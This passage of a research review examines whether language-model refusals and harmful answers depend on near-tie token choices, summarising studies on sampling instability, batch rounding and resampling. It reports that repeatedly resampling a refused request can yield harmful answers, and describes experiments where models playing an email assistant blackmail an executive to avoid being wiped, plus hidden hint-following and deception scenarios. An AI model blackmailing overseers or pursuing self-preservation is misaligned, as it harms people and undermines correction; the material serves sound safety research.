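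The drop occurs at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. These tokens are essentially the same in every answer, so the model has no real choice of token there. A near-tie therefore can't cause the drop, though one could still occur afterward, at the first word of the answer.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. Two of the models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, had previously given harmful answers to 19–38% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that reasoning made three of their models more compliant.

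It is less certain that the high signal during the reasoning is an intention to refuse. The refused examples were harmful requests and the answered ones came from ordinary conversations, so the classifier may partly detect harmful content. A model could recognise harm throughout its reasoning without intending to refuse. The head experiment shows that these components affect the outcome, but it can't show what the classifier measured.

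The timing also conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results. They studied some of the same DeepSeek-R1 models and found that the refusal signal dropped at the first generated token, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it stayed high until the reasoning ended. The two groups derived their signals differently, and at least one signal probably measures something other than refusal.

### Whether a token decides the outcome

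For most prompts in these studies, the model's internal state seems to determine whether it will refuse before it writes a word, and the first token usually reflects that outcome. Activations near the end of the prompt predict refusal well, and changing a few of them changes how the answer begins.

But a token that the model would rarely have chosen can still override the state that the prompt created. When Qi and colleagues made chat models continue from a harmful opening, many more of the answers were harmful. Yang and colleagues replaced the first word of the reasoning with "Safety", which made harmful answers much less common.

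These forced tokens were mostly unlikely ones, so they are evidence about forks where the model was confident. A near-tie between refusing and complying would arise when the internal state is balanced, and a random draw could then decide the answer. Ri and colleagues' averages don't rule out a minority of such prompts. To estimate the size of that minority, researchers would need to record the top-two margin, the internal signal and the outcomes of repeated sampling for the same prompts, which none of these studies did.

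## Tests with random seeds, temperature and rounding error

If a refusal depends on a near-tie, running the same prompt again with a different random seed, or on hardware that rounds slightly differently, should sometimes produce a harmful answer instead. Researchers have tried both. Sampling with a new seed can pick an unlikely token at any step, whereas rounding can normally change the chosen token only when the top two are almost equally likely.

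### The same request with different seeds

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests had a label flip, meaning that their 20 answers didn't all get the same label.

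The next table shows the share of requests at each temperature whose five answers include a label flip. Comparing answers at the same temperature separates the effect of the seed from the effect of changing the temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
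| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Instability more than doubled between temperature 0 and temperature 1. Even at temperature 1, about 80% of requests got the same label all five times.

Many label flips are also milder than a switch from refusing to helping. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests had at least one label flip in the 20 answers. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the figure drops to 11.4%, so in more than half of the requests with a flip, the model only moved between refusing and partly complying.

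Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that test, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models don't clearly classify reproducing copyrighted text as either harmful or harmless. If so, much of this instability concerns what the policy forbids, and little of it involves dangerous instructions.

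Higher temperatures didn't make the models more compliant overall. The models complied fully in 3.0% of answers at temperature 1, the lowest rate at any temperature tested, although Larsen suspects that some of the answers at that setting were too incoherent to be useful.

A safety test that runs each prompt once can give a misleading result. Larsen estimated how often this happens for Llama-3.1-8B by comparing single answers with the majority label. Across all temperatures, a single answer got the wrong label for about 7.5% of requests. With the temperature fixed, the error rate was 1.3% under greedy decoding and 9.7% at temperature 1, so most of the 7.5% comes from sampling.

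Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found a smaller effect of temperature. With 100 answers per prompt, the small model Gemma-3N-E4B failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The failure rate at temperature 0, where there is no sampling, was nearly three-quarters of the rate at temperature 1.

Label flips under sampling are weak evidence about near-ties, because they don't require a small margin. Suppose one step decides the outcome, the model chooses between two tokens there, and the refusal margin is 2.94. At temperature 1, the model favors refusing by 19 to 1, so it picks the unsafe token 5% of the time. About 23% of such requests would show a label flip with five sampled answers each, and 64% would with 20.

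### Repeated attempts after a refusal

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used more repetition with an older model, Llama-2-7B. They first sent 50 harmful requests once each, without a jailbreak, and none of their three scoring methods found a successful answer. They then sent each request unchanged 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

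| How the researchers scored the answers | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring specific and convincing help | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | about 42% |

The 100% is misleading because it includes incoherent answers, which also contain no refusal phrase. The researchers found some among the 100. The two lowest figures are more believable, and the author's reading largely agreed with Qwen3-30B on the cases it counted as successes. Even 42% is far above the zero from the single-answer test.

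A request has an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 100 if each answer has just a 0.7% chance of being harmful. With plain sampling, a single step could create that chance even if its margin was wide. But Nguyen and colleagues also used top-p filtering at 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and drops the rest. If the top token alone has a probability of 90% or more, the model can't pick any other. When there are only two possible tokens, the runner-up can appear only if the margin is below about 2.2.

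Because of the filter, the model departed from its top choice only at steps that were at least somewhat uncertain. The filter would impose that pattern on any model, so the experiment can't show whether failures tend to occur at small margins. It does suggest that close to half of the requests could fail without the model ever sampling a token when another was strongly favored. Larsen did not use this filter.

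### Label flips at temperature zero

Larsen's table shows label flips at temperature 0 in every model, although greedy decoding should remove the variation between seeds. Some of the flips come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could give two labels to the same text.

Larsen checked the judge's consistency on requests for which all five greedy answers were identical, character for character. The judge gave mixed labels to one of Llama-3.1-8B's 643 such requests and to nine of Qwen2.5-7B's 154 (5.8%). If the judge were equally inconsistent on Qwen's other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 label flips. By the same calculation, it would account for only one or two of Llama's roughly 45 flips, so most of those probably reflect real changes in the text.

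Those changes in the text most likely come from rounding.

### How rounding changes a token

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

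A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers inside the network. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how many other prompts are in its batch.

Yuan and colleagues show how this changed one greedy answer. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another, both had about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, so it wrote "have". The difference between the two words' log-probabilities had changed by only about 0.125.

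These shifts don't seem to depend on how confident the model is. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each general-knowledge question 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using four main models and four types of processor. Logits moved by similar amounts whether a token's probability was near 0, near 1 or in between, but probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

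Softmax explains the difference. In the two-token case, a small change Δ in the margin changes a token's probability p by about

p(1 − p) · Δ

A shift of 0.1 moves a 50% token by 2.5 percentage points, but a 99% token by only 0.1 points.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested whether batch size, position in the text, entropy and five other quantities predict how much the margin shifts. None changed the typical size of the shift by more than about 30%. Only the number format had a large effect. Shifts were eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits of precision. Fu and colleagues found somewhat larger variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, so the role of batch size isn't settled.

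Variation in batch size is close to a natural experiment because the resulting rounding differences shift every step by a similar amount, whether the model is refusing, complying or doing arithmetic. Which tokens change depends mainly on the gap between the top two candidates' scores.

### How many tokens change

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16 on passages of encyclopedia text, first with each passage alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). No token changed when they ran the passages alone twice, so batching caused the changes.

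All 62 token flips happened at near-ties, where the margin was below 0.05. These made up 4.3% of the steps, and the top token stayed the same at more than 95% of them.

The band is wider in bfloat16. The researchers counted 197 token flips in roughly 30,000 steps from a related model they had fine-tuned on maths problems. The median margin at the flips was 0.125, and the largest was 0.5.

A count of zero changed margins can result from the particular text length and batch size tested. In one bfloat16 test, batching changed no margins when the text was 512 tokens long, but more than half of them at 256 tokens. At 384 tokens, it changed about half with batches of 8 or 16 and none with a batch of 32. A published rate of token flips therefore means little without the text length and batch size.

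Chu and colleagues measured token flips in five larger models running in bfloat16 on maths and coding problems. They compared each batched answer with a reference computed in a fixed order, and stopped counting once the two texts differed. The chosen token changed at 0.3–1.3% of steps.

In four of the models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three candidates. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. In about 10% of its token flips, the token from the reference run ranked outside the top 50 in the batched run. An ordinary rounding shift can't move a token that far, so some of this model's flips may not have been near-ties.

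### How common near-ties are

Chu and colleagues wanted to make answers reproducible without repeating every computation. Their method, MarginGate, recomputes a step in a fixed order only when the margin between its top two tokens falls below a threshold. They raised the threshold for each model until every test answer matched the reference.

| Model | Steps with a token flip (maths) | Steps with a margin below 2 | Threshold that made all answers match | Steps below that threshold |
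|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 8.2% | 1 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 11.8% | 4 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 9.0% | 4 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 12.1% | 8 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 19.7% | 16 | 49.5% |

In every model except the smallest, between 15% and 50% of steps fall below the threshold that MarginGate needs. This is not a base rate of near-ties, because at temperature 1 a margin of 4 makes the top token 55 times as likely as the runner-up, and a margin of 16 makes it almost nine million times as likely.

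A single missed token flip can spoil a whole answer, so the thresholds have to be high enough to cover the rarest and widest cases. A threshold of 0.5 was already enough to make 99.2% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers and 97.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's match. Each model's largest logit shift in the calibration runs also differed, from 0.52 in Llama-3.2-1B to 4.21 in Qwen2.5-7B. By the 2e bound, a shift of 4.21 could in principle overturn a margin of 8.4, which is too wide to count as a near-tie.

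Lower thresholds give a better idea of how common close choices are. The next table combines figures from both groups.

| Threshold | Qwen2.5-0.5B, reading encyclopedia text | Llama-3.2-1B, writing maths solutions | Llama-3.1-8B, writing maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 17.5% | 1.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 31.8% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 8.2% | 11.8% |

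At a threshold of 1, more than half of the steps in the first column count as near-ties, but only about one in twenty in the second. The kind of text probably contributes more to this gap than the difference between the models. The Qwen model was predicting someone else's prose, which could continue in many ways, while the Llama models were writing their own solutions.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had the same problem. With a threshold of 4, they flagged 79–88% of steps when base models predicted general prose. Models with seven billion parameters were nearly as uncertain as one with 350 million. For a chat model answering maths questions, the share of flagged steps fell to 41%.

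Suppose 20% of harmful answers begin at steps with a margin below 0.5. Near-ties would be under-represented among failures compared with the Qwen column, but over-represented about fivefold compared with the Llama-3.1-8B column. The base rate therefore has to come from the same model writing the same kind of answer. Neither group measured one for refusals or harmful answers.

### From a changed token to a changed refusal

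The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to contain a token flip. At Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 0.48% per step, a 20-token refusal has about a 9% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token answer has a 76% chance. Reasoning models write much longer answers. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 500 maths problems with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In bfloat16, the answers diverged at some point across these combinations for more than 90% of the problems. In float32, which keeps 16 more binary digits, they diverged for only 2.2%.

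Most of these changes don't affect the outcome. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs of four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes, some of them written in disguised characters. Only 12–58% of the answers were identical from one run to the next, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases. Dividing the highest rate of changed verdicts by the lowest rate of changed text shows that at most about one in ten changed answers got a different verdict.

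The changes in verdict also nearly cancelled out. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests differed by 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. The judge counted irrelevant answers as refusals, so some changes in verdict may not be switches between refusing and helping.

Even a few per cent matters for a model with millions of users if the changes are real and tend towards harm. Kadadekar tested both conditions.

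### Kadadekar's paired tests

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes four linked studies, all with greedy decoding. They run the same prompt under different batch conditions and compare the labels of the answers. Kadadekar included safety prompts, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, and capability prompts, such as exam questions. Without the capability prompts, a researcher could mistake ordinary instability for a weakness in safety training.

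The initial study used three models with one to three billion parameters and 31,410 scored answers. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. On a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include more unstable cases, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Taken at face value, these rates mean that refusals were three to four times as likely to change as exam answers.

A reviewer read 63 answers that the automatic scoring had flagged as changed and found that only 17 had really changed in behavior. The other 46 had only harmless differences, such as a refusal in different words. Kadadekar estimates the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or one case in 600. This is close to the uncorrected rate for capability labels, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The correction also relies on one reviewer's judgment, which no second reviewer checked.

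Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The difference between safety and capability disappeared, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Between zero and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. The type of safety training didn't predict how often a model's safety labels changed, but 15 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

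How often the model's text changed at all predicted the rate of safety label flips much better, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that refusals flip for the same reason that other text changes. A model with many close choices will have some that affect refusals, and refusing doesn't seem to make those choices especially close.

The direction of the label flips varied between the studies.

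| Study | Label flips in the unsafe direction | Label flips in the safe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, after an automatic audit | 26 | 18 |
| Fifteen models | 81 | 159 |
| Different prompts sharing a batch | 28 | 3 |

The largest study found nearly twice as many changes from compliance to refusal as from refusal to compliance. However, it relied on automatic pattern matching, and the manual review had already shown that automatic scoring can produce many false alarms.

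The last row shows the most worrying result. In that study, Kadadekar varied which other prompts shared the batch and kept the batch size at eight. Kadadekar detected no change in the overall failure rate, but the test could have missed any change smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 label flips, 28 went in the unsafe direction, far more than chance would produce if the flips were independent. They may not be, because they were pooled from three conditions and the same few prompts could have flipped in each. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the prompts had shared a batch. The imbalance deserves a larger test, but it doesn't outweigh the opposite imbalance across 15 models.

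The fourth study tested whether rounding caused the label changes. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed in the initial study and reran them in two ways on the same processor. With the standard software, 22 labels changed, all on safety prompts. With a setting that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, no label or word of the text changed.

Kadadekar's batch comparison is the most direct evidence so far that a refusal can depend on a near-tie. Both batch conditions used the same prompt, model and decoding rule, so the two answers must have matched up to some token where rounding reversed the order of the leading candidates, after which only one answer went on to refuse. Kadadekar compared answers and didn't record logits, so the small margins are inferred from what rounding can do. The models were also small, and the results might differ on a larger model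 or another processor.

The 55 cases were hand-picked, so 22 out of 55 isn't a general rate. The estimate of one case in 600 is a better guide to how often batch size changes an outcome in these small models. Even at the highest rates Zhang and colleagues measured, more than 95% of verdicts stayed the same. Under greedy decoding, then, few refusals are close enough to a tie for rounding to reverse them.

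### Failures that rounding leaves alone

Most failures under greedy decoding recur when the same prompt is repeated. In Larsen's study, about 21% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers across all temperatures weren't full refusals, but only 5.1% of requests got different labels on different runs at temperature 0. Unless greedy decoding made the model refuse far more often, most of the requests it didn't fully refuse must have got the same label every time. Broadwater saw something similar when four models, including GPT-4o, answered about 225 prompts three times each at temperature 0. Over 80% of the prompt-model pairs never failed, and a small set of pairs produced most of the failures, with several failing all three times.

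A stable failure shows only that rounding error was too small to change it. Shifts are small in float16, so a step with a margin of 0.3 would almost never change, even though it is a near-tie at a threshold of 0.5. The test couldn't distinguish that step from one with a margin of 10. Stable failures are therefore not evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, and the rare unstable failures are not enough to establish it.

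Training can widen the margin between the two most likely tokens and so reduce token flips, but fewer flips wouldn't show whether the stable failures had become less likely. These tests can miss many confident failures. In more than half of the dilemmas that Jaipersaud and Creager studied, the model chose the harmful letter with a probability near one, and it would keep choosing that letter at any batch size.

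## Experiments that resample an answer from many points

Unlike rounding, which can only reverse very close choices, resampling can show what would have followed if the model had taken a less likely token. A researcher keeps an answer up to some point, lets the model write many new endings from there, and counts how many turn out harmful, deceptive or wrong. Repeating this at many points shows where the outcome was still open and where it became settled. To test the near-tie hypothesis, the researcher would also have to record the token scores at those points, which few of these studies did.

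### Two ways to measure the effect of a token

One method tries two different tokens at the same step and compares the endings that follow each; the difference is the outcome shift. The other method keeps the answer unchanged and compares endings sampled from just before a token with endings sampled from just after it. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* uses this method, as do Ko and colleagues. It measures the change in the chance of an outcome when the model writes the token, which can be called the jump.

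The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the model writes a token to which it gave probability p. Let q be the chance of a harmful ending before that token, q₁ the chance after it, and q₂ the average chance after the tokens the model might have written instead. Then

q = p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂

jump = q₁ − q = (1 − p)(q₁ − q₂)

Since q₁ and q₂ are probabilities, the jump is at most 1 − p. In the invented example below, the model has two candidate tokens. It writes the one that always leads to a safe ending, while the other always leads to a harmful ending.

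| Probability of the safe token | Top-two margin | Chance of harm before it | Chance of harm after it | Size of the jump | Size of the outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 100 points |
| 70% | 0.85 | 30% | 0% | 30 points | 100 points |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1% | 0% | 1 point | 100 points |

All three steps are forks with the largest possible outcome shift, but a search for jumps would miss the last one unless the model happened to write the 1% token. Such searches therefore find forks mainly where the model was uncertain or wrote an unlikely token, even if forks where it was confident are just as common.

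This limit casts doubt on Ko and colleagues' finding that nearly half of Qwen3-8B's failure triggers occur at near-certain steps. If they sampled their continuations from the same probabilities, a token with a probability above 99% can't lower the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point, and 64 continuations are far too few to detect so small a drop. Many of those triggers may be chance fluctuations that passed the statistical test, as some will when a study tests every token of a long solution. That would weaken the evidence from mathematics against the strong form of the hypothesis, but it wouldn't support the strong form, because the method couldn't detect confident forks even if they were common.

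Resampling also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 64 endings from every token of a 300-token answer generates about 2.9 million tokens if the endings average 150 tokens. The Phi-4 researchers reduced the computation with a search that splits the answer into segments. It measures the chance of success at both ends of a segment and splits the segment again if the chance has changed by more than a set amount, down to single tokens. The search can miss a fork when the chance of success falls and then recovers within one segment, because the two changes cancel.

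### Forking Paths Analysis

The best-known study of this kind is *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024). It tests whether replacing one token with a likely alternative can change the rest of an answer from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The method has five steps.

1. Generate one answer, usually by greedy decoding, and record the most likely tokens at each step.
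2. At each step, write in every candidate with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten of them) and sample 30 endings from each.
3. Have a second model extract the final answer from every ending.
4. Combine the endings into an outcome distribution oₜ, which gives the probability of each final answer at step t. Endings that follow a likely token count for more: oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w, where oₜ,w is the distribution after token w.
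5. Measure how far oₜ has moved from its starting point and fit straight lines to that distance over time. A statistical test then asks whether the series contains at least one sudden break, called a change point.

The researchers accepted a change point only when a break was at least nine times as probable as no break under their statistical model of the data. Analyzing one answer took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

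A second test on the same data, called survival analysis, looks for alternative tokens that would have moved the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, that distance is about 42 percentage points. The survival rate is the chance of reaching the end of the answer without sampling any such token.

| Task | Answers with at least one change point | Average survival rate |
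|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 33% |
| Maths, open answer | 27% | 18% |
| Knowledge questions, multiple choice | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

The two tests give different results about where the forks are. In the coin task, an answer has no change points but only a 20% chance of surviving. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of change points in an answer and its survival rate. The limit on jumps may explain this, because an alternative with a 5% probability can't move the outcome distribution by more than about five percentage points, and the change-point test doesn't detect shifts that small. But 30 such alternatives in one answer would reduce its survival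 rate to about 21%.

In one physics question, the outcome settled on a wrong answer when the model wrote the "9" of "9.8". The model had given "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, a top-two margin of 0.62, so the step is a near-tie at a threshold of 1 but not at 0.5. In a maths problem, the change point was an opening parenthesis before an optional remark, and a reader would be unlikely to see that token as a decision.

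Bigelow and colleagues also tested whether forks are simply tokens that the model was unlikely to write. If so, forks should occur where the greedy token has a relatively low probability. They compared the greedy token's probability at each step with the probability of a change point there. The correlation was minimal and slightly positive, and many of the strongest change points fell on high-probability tokens, which counts against the hypothesis.

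A strong change point at a token with a probability near 100% is weaker counterevidence than it looks. Such a token can't cause a large jump in the outcome distribution, so the change point needs another explanation. The fitted lines may place a break a token or two away from the real fork. The test also tended to report false breaks when the distribution barely moved, so the researchers had to tune it and add noise. They weighted each sampled ending by its probability, so the limit on jumps holds only roughly for their data.

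The top token's probability doesn't determine its margin over the second token, since a top token at 50% may or may not have a second token close to it in probability. The study also tried no alternative below 5%, so it couldn't test replacements at steps where the top token had more than 95%. The result shows that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to forks in GPT-3.5, but not how many forks occur where the top token has a high probability.

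### High-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning

A year later, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same term, "forking token", for something else, a token whose entropy was in the highest fifth. The researchers collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's reasoning about competition maths problems, sampled at temperature 1. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest entropy were often connectors such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the tokens with the lowest entropy included word endings and parts of formulas.

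Any step with a top-two margin of 0.4 or less has an entropy above 0.672, since even a choice between only two tokens has an entropy of 0.673 at that margin. So the high-entropy fifth includes every near-tie at a threshold of 0.4, along with some steps that aren't near-ties.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these tokens act as forks by changing the temperature at only the high-entropy steps or only the other steps, and keeping it at 1 everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy steps reduced the model's maths scores much more than lowering it at the other steps. Raising it at high-entropy steps gave much better scores than raising it at the other steps, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

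The first result follows partly from the setup, because the model would have taken its top choice at most low-entropy steps anyway. The second result shows that changing a confident token can do great damage. If a higher temperature inserts a stray fragment into a formula, the solution may never recover, so that step has a large outcome shift even though the model was almost certain. The experiment is good evidence that the model benefits from variety at uncertain steps. But Wang and colleagues changed thousands of steps at once and didn't resample from individual tokens, so they couldn't tell which high-entropy tokens affected the final answer.

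Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object that high entropy often marks a choice between interchangeable wordings. In their example, a model was divided between "company" and "company's", which was unrelated to its conclusion. They therefore added a resampling test. For each answer, they took the five steps with the highest entropy, substituted each of the three most likely alternatives, and sampled ten endings from each. A step counted as a fork only if at least one alternative changed the final answer in more than half of its endings.

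They applied this to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to decide whether two figures in a company's reports refer to the same fact. In one answer, the forks were the choices between 2024 and 2023, between two readings of an accounting term, and between "different" and "consistent" in the verdict. With some training methods, the forks were more often words such as "but", "if" and "because", so connectors aren't always harmless.

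The test resamples only the five most uncertain steps, so it can remove false forks from the list but can't add missing ones. If the model confidently chose the wrong year, that step would never be resampled.

Other studies of reasoning also give mixed results. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) marked the tokens that plan the next part of a solution. More than half of these planning tokens were in the top 30% of all tokens by entropy. But fewer than 10% of the tokens in that top 30% were planning tokens, and most of the rest varied only in phrasing. If planning tokens were the forks, a monitor that flagged the top 30% would find more than half of them, but it would also raise more than nine false alarms for each fork it found.

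*TIDE* (2026) found a stronger link. Multiplying a token's deviation score by a function of the token's entropy identified pivotal tokens better than the deviation score alone. Disturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest combined scores reduced accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) found almost no link. It knocked out particular tokens and measured how much a model's results changed on a set of maths problems. That change had a correlation with entropy of less than 0.07 in either direction. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviewed this literature and found no agreement on whether high entropy marks real forks or only uncertainty.

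### Why the studies disagree about forks

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, each of which rules out some forks in advance.

| Source | What counts as a fork | Forks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A token in the most uncertain fifth | Every fork at a confident step |
| Pang and colleagues | One of the five most uncertain steps, if a substitute usually changes the final answer | Every fork outside those five steps |
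| Bigelow and colleagues, change points | A sudden break in the outcome distribution | Forks where the alternatives were unlikely |
| Bigelow and colleagues, survival analysis | A likely alternative that would greatly change the outcome distribution | Forks where every alternative was below 5% |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | A token with a large jump in the chance of success | Forks where the model wrote a near-certain token |

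Every definition in the table favors uncertain steps. Jaipersaud and Creager's letter experiment, which forced both letters, had no such restriction, and the model was confident at most of the forks the experiment found. This contrast suggests that the choice of method strongly affects how common confident forks appear to be, though it doesn't settle how common they are in ordinary text.

It can be reasonable to leave out unlikely alternatives, since a developer may care only about tokens the model might actually write. Bigelow and colleagues point out that almost any token could become a fork if a researcher forced in a strange enough replacement, as in a story about someone who wakes up "in a coconut". But a 5% floor is far too high when millions of people send similar requests, because even a 0.1% chance then matters. An enrichment ratio calculated with that floor would describe only the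 forks a user is likely to encounter within a few attempts.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail

The studies above all concern ordinary tasks, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to misconduct. In its scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers tested two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1, and a Nemotron version of Llama. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. A judge model sorted the endings into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

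A resampled sentence, unlike a resampled token, can repeat the original in other words, and most new samples may do so when the preceding text strongly constrains the sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, found that this happens more with some kinds of sentence than others, and that counting the repeats can make a sentence look more important than it is. Macar and colleagues therefore kept only replacements with a clearly different meaning, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of endings changed.

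By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. The model often restated the removed idea a few sentences later, so removing it once had little effect. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this took. They then compared the endings again, using only traces in which the idea never returned.

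Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience. They disappeared after one to four attempts. Their absence hardly changed the endings, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, that is a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive a threat, had the largest effect.

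Macar and colleagues describe the result on self-preservation as a null finding and don't claim to have shown that the models lack such a motive. The result also comes from a single scenario and only from traces that ended in blackmail.

The resilience of plans is a problem for the near-tie hypothesis. Suppose the model almost wrote a different token just before it first stated the plan to threaten the executive. If it had written that token, it might well have come up with the same plan two sentences later. The outcome shift at that near-tie would then be small, even though the plan itself mattered a great deal. A safety system that corrected one token would often have to correct more tokens each time the plan reappeared.

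The study is also relevant to experiments that force a token or phrase into an answer. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another context, usually changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences the model itself produced at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail completely. A judge rated 24.5% of the handwritten insertions as having no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

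Experiments that insert text the model was unlikely to write can underestimate the effect of a natural change of direction. This doesn't always happen, because Yang and colleagues found a large effect when they forced the first word to be "Safety". A first word may influence what follows more than a sentence inserted into a long argument for the opposite conclusion.

### Failures that build up gradually

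Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a bad outcome can develop without any fork. They gave multiple-choice questions to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, each with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

They then removed the hint from the prompt, copied in the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 endings. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the trace, with no spike at any one sentence. Across the traces, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so it apparently reconsidered less.

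Each sentence in such a trace makes the wrong answer slightly more likely. Many near-ties may contribute, but the failure doesn't begin at any one of them, so neither form of the hypothesis describes this case well. The failures were wrong answers to test questions, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with harmful requests.

### Where a model commits to deception

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for turning points on a much larger scale. They built five settings in which deception is advantageous but not requested in any prompt.

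- In a card game, a player lies about the cards it has put face down.
- A guide who is paid per instruction leads someone through a maze by a longer route.
- A financial adviser recommends a worse product that pays a higher commission.
- A car seller hides a known defect.
- A job candidate claims to have a better offer from another employer.

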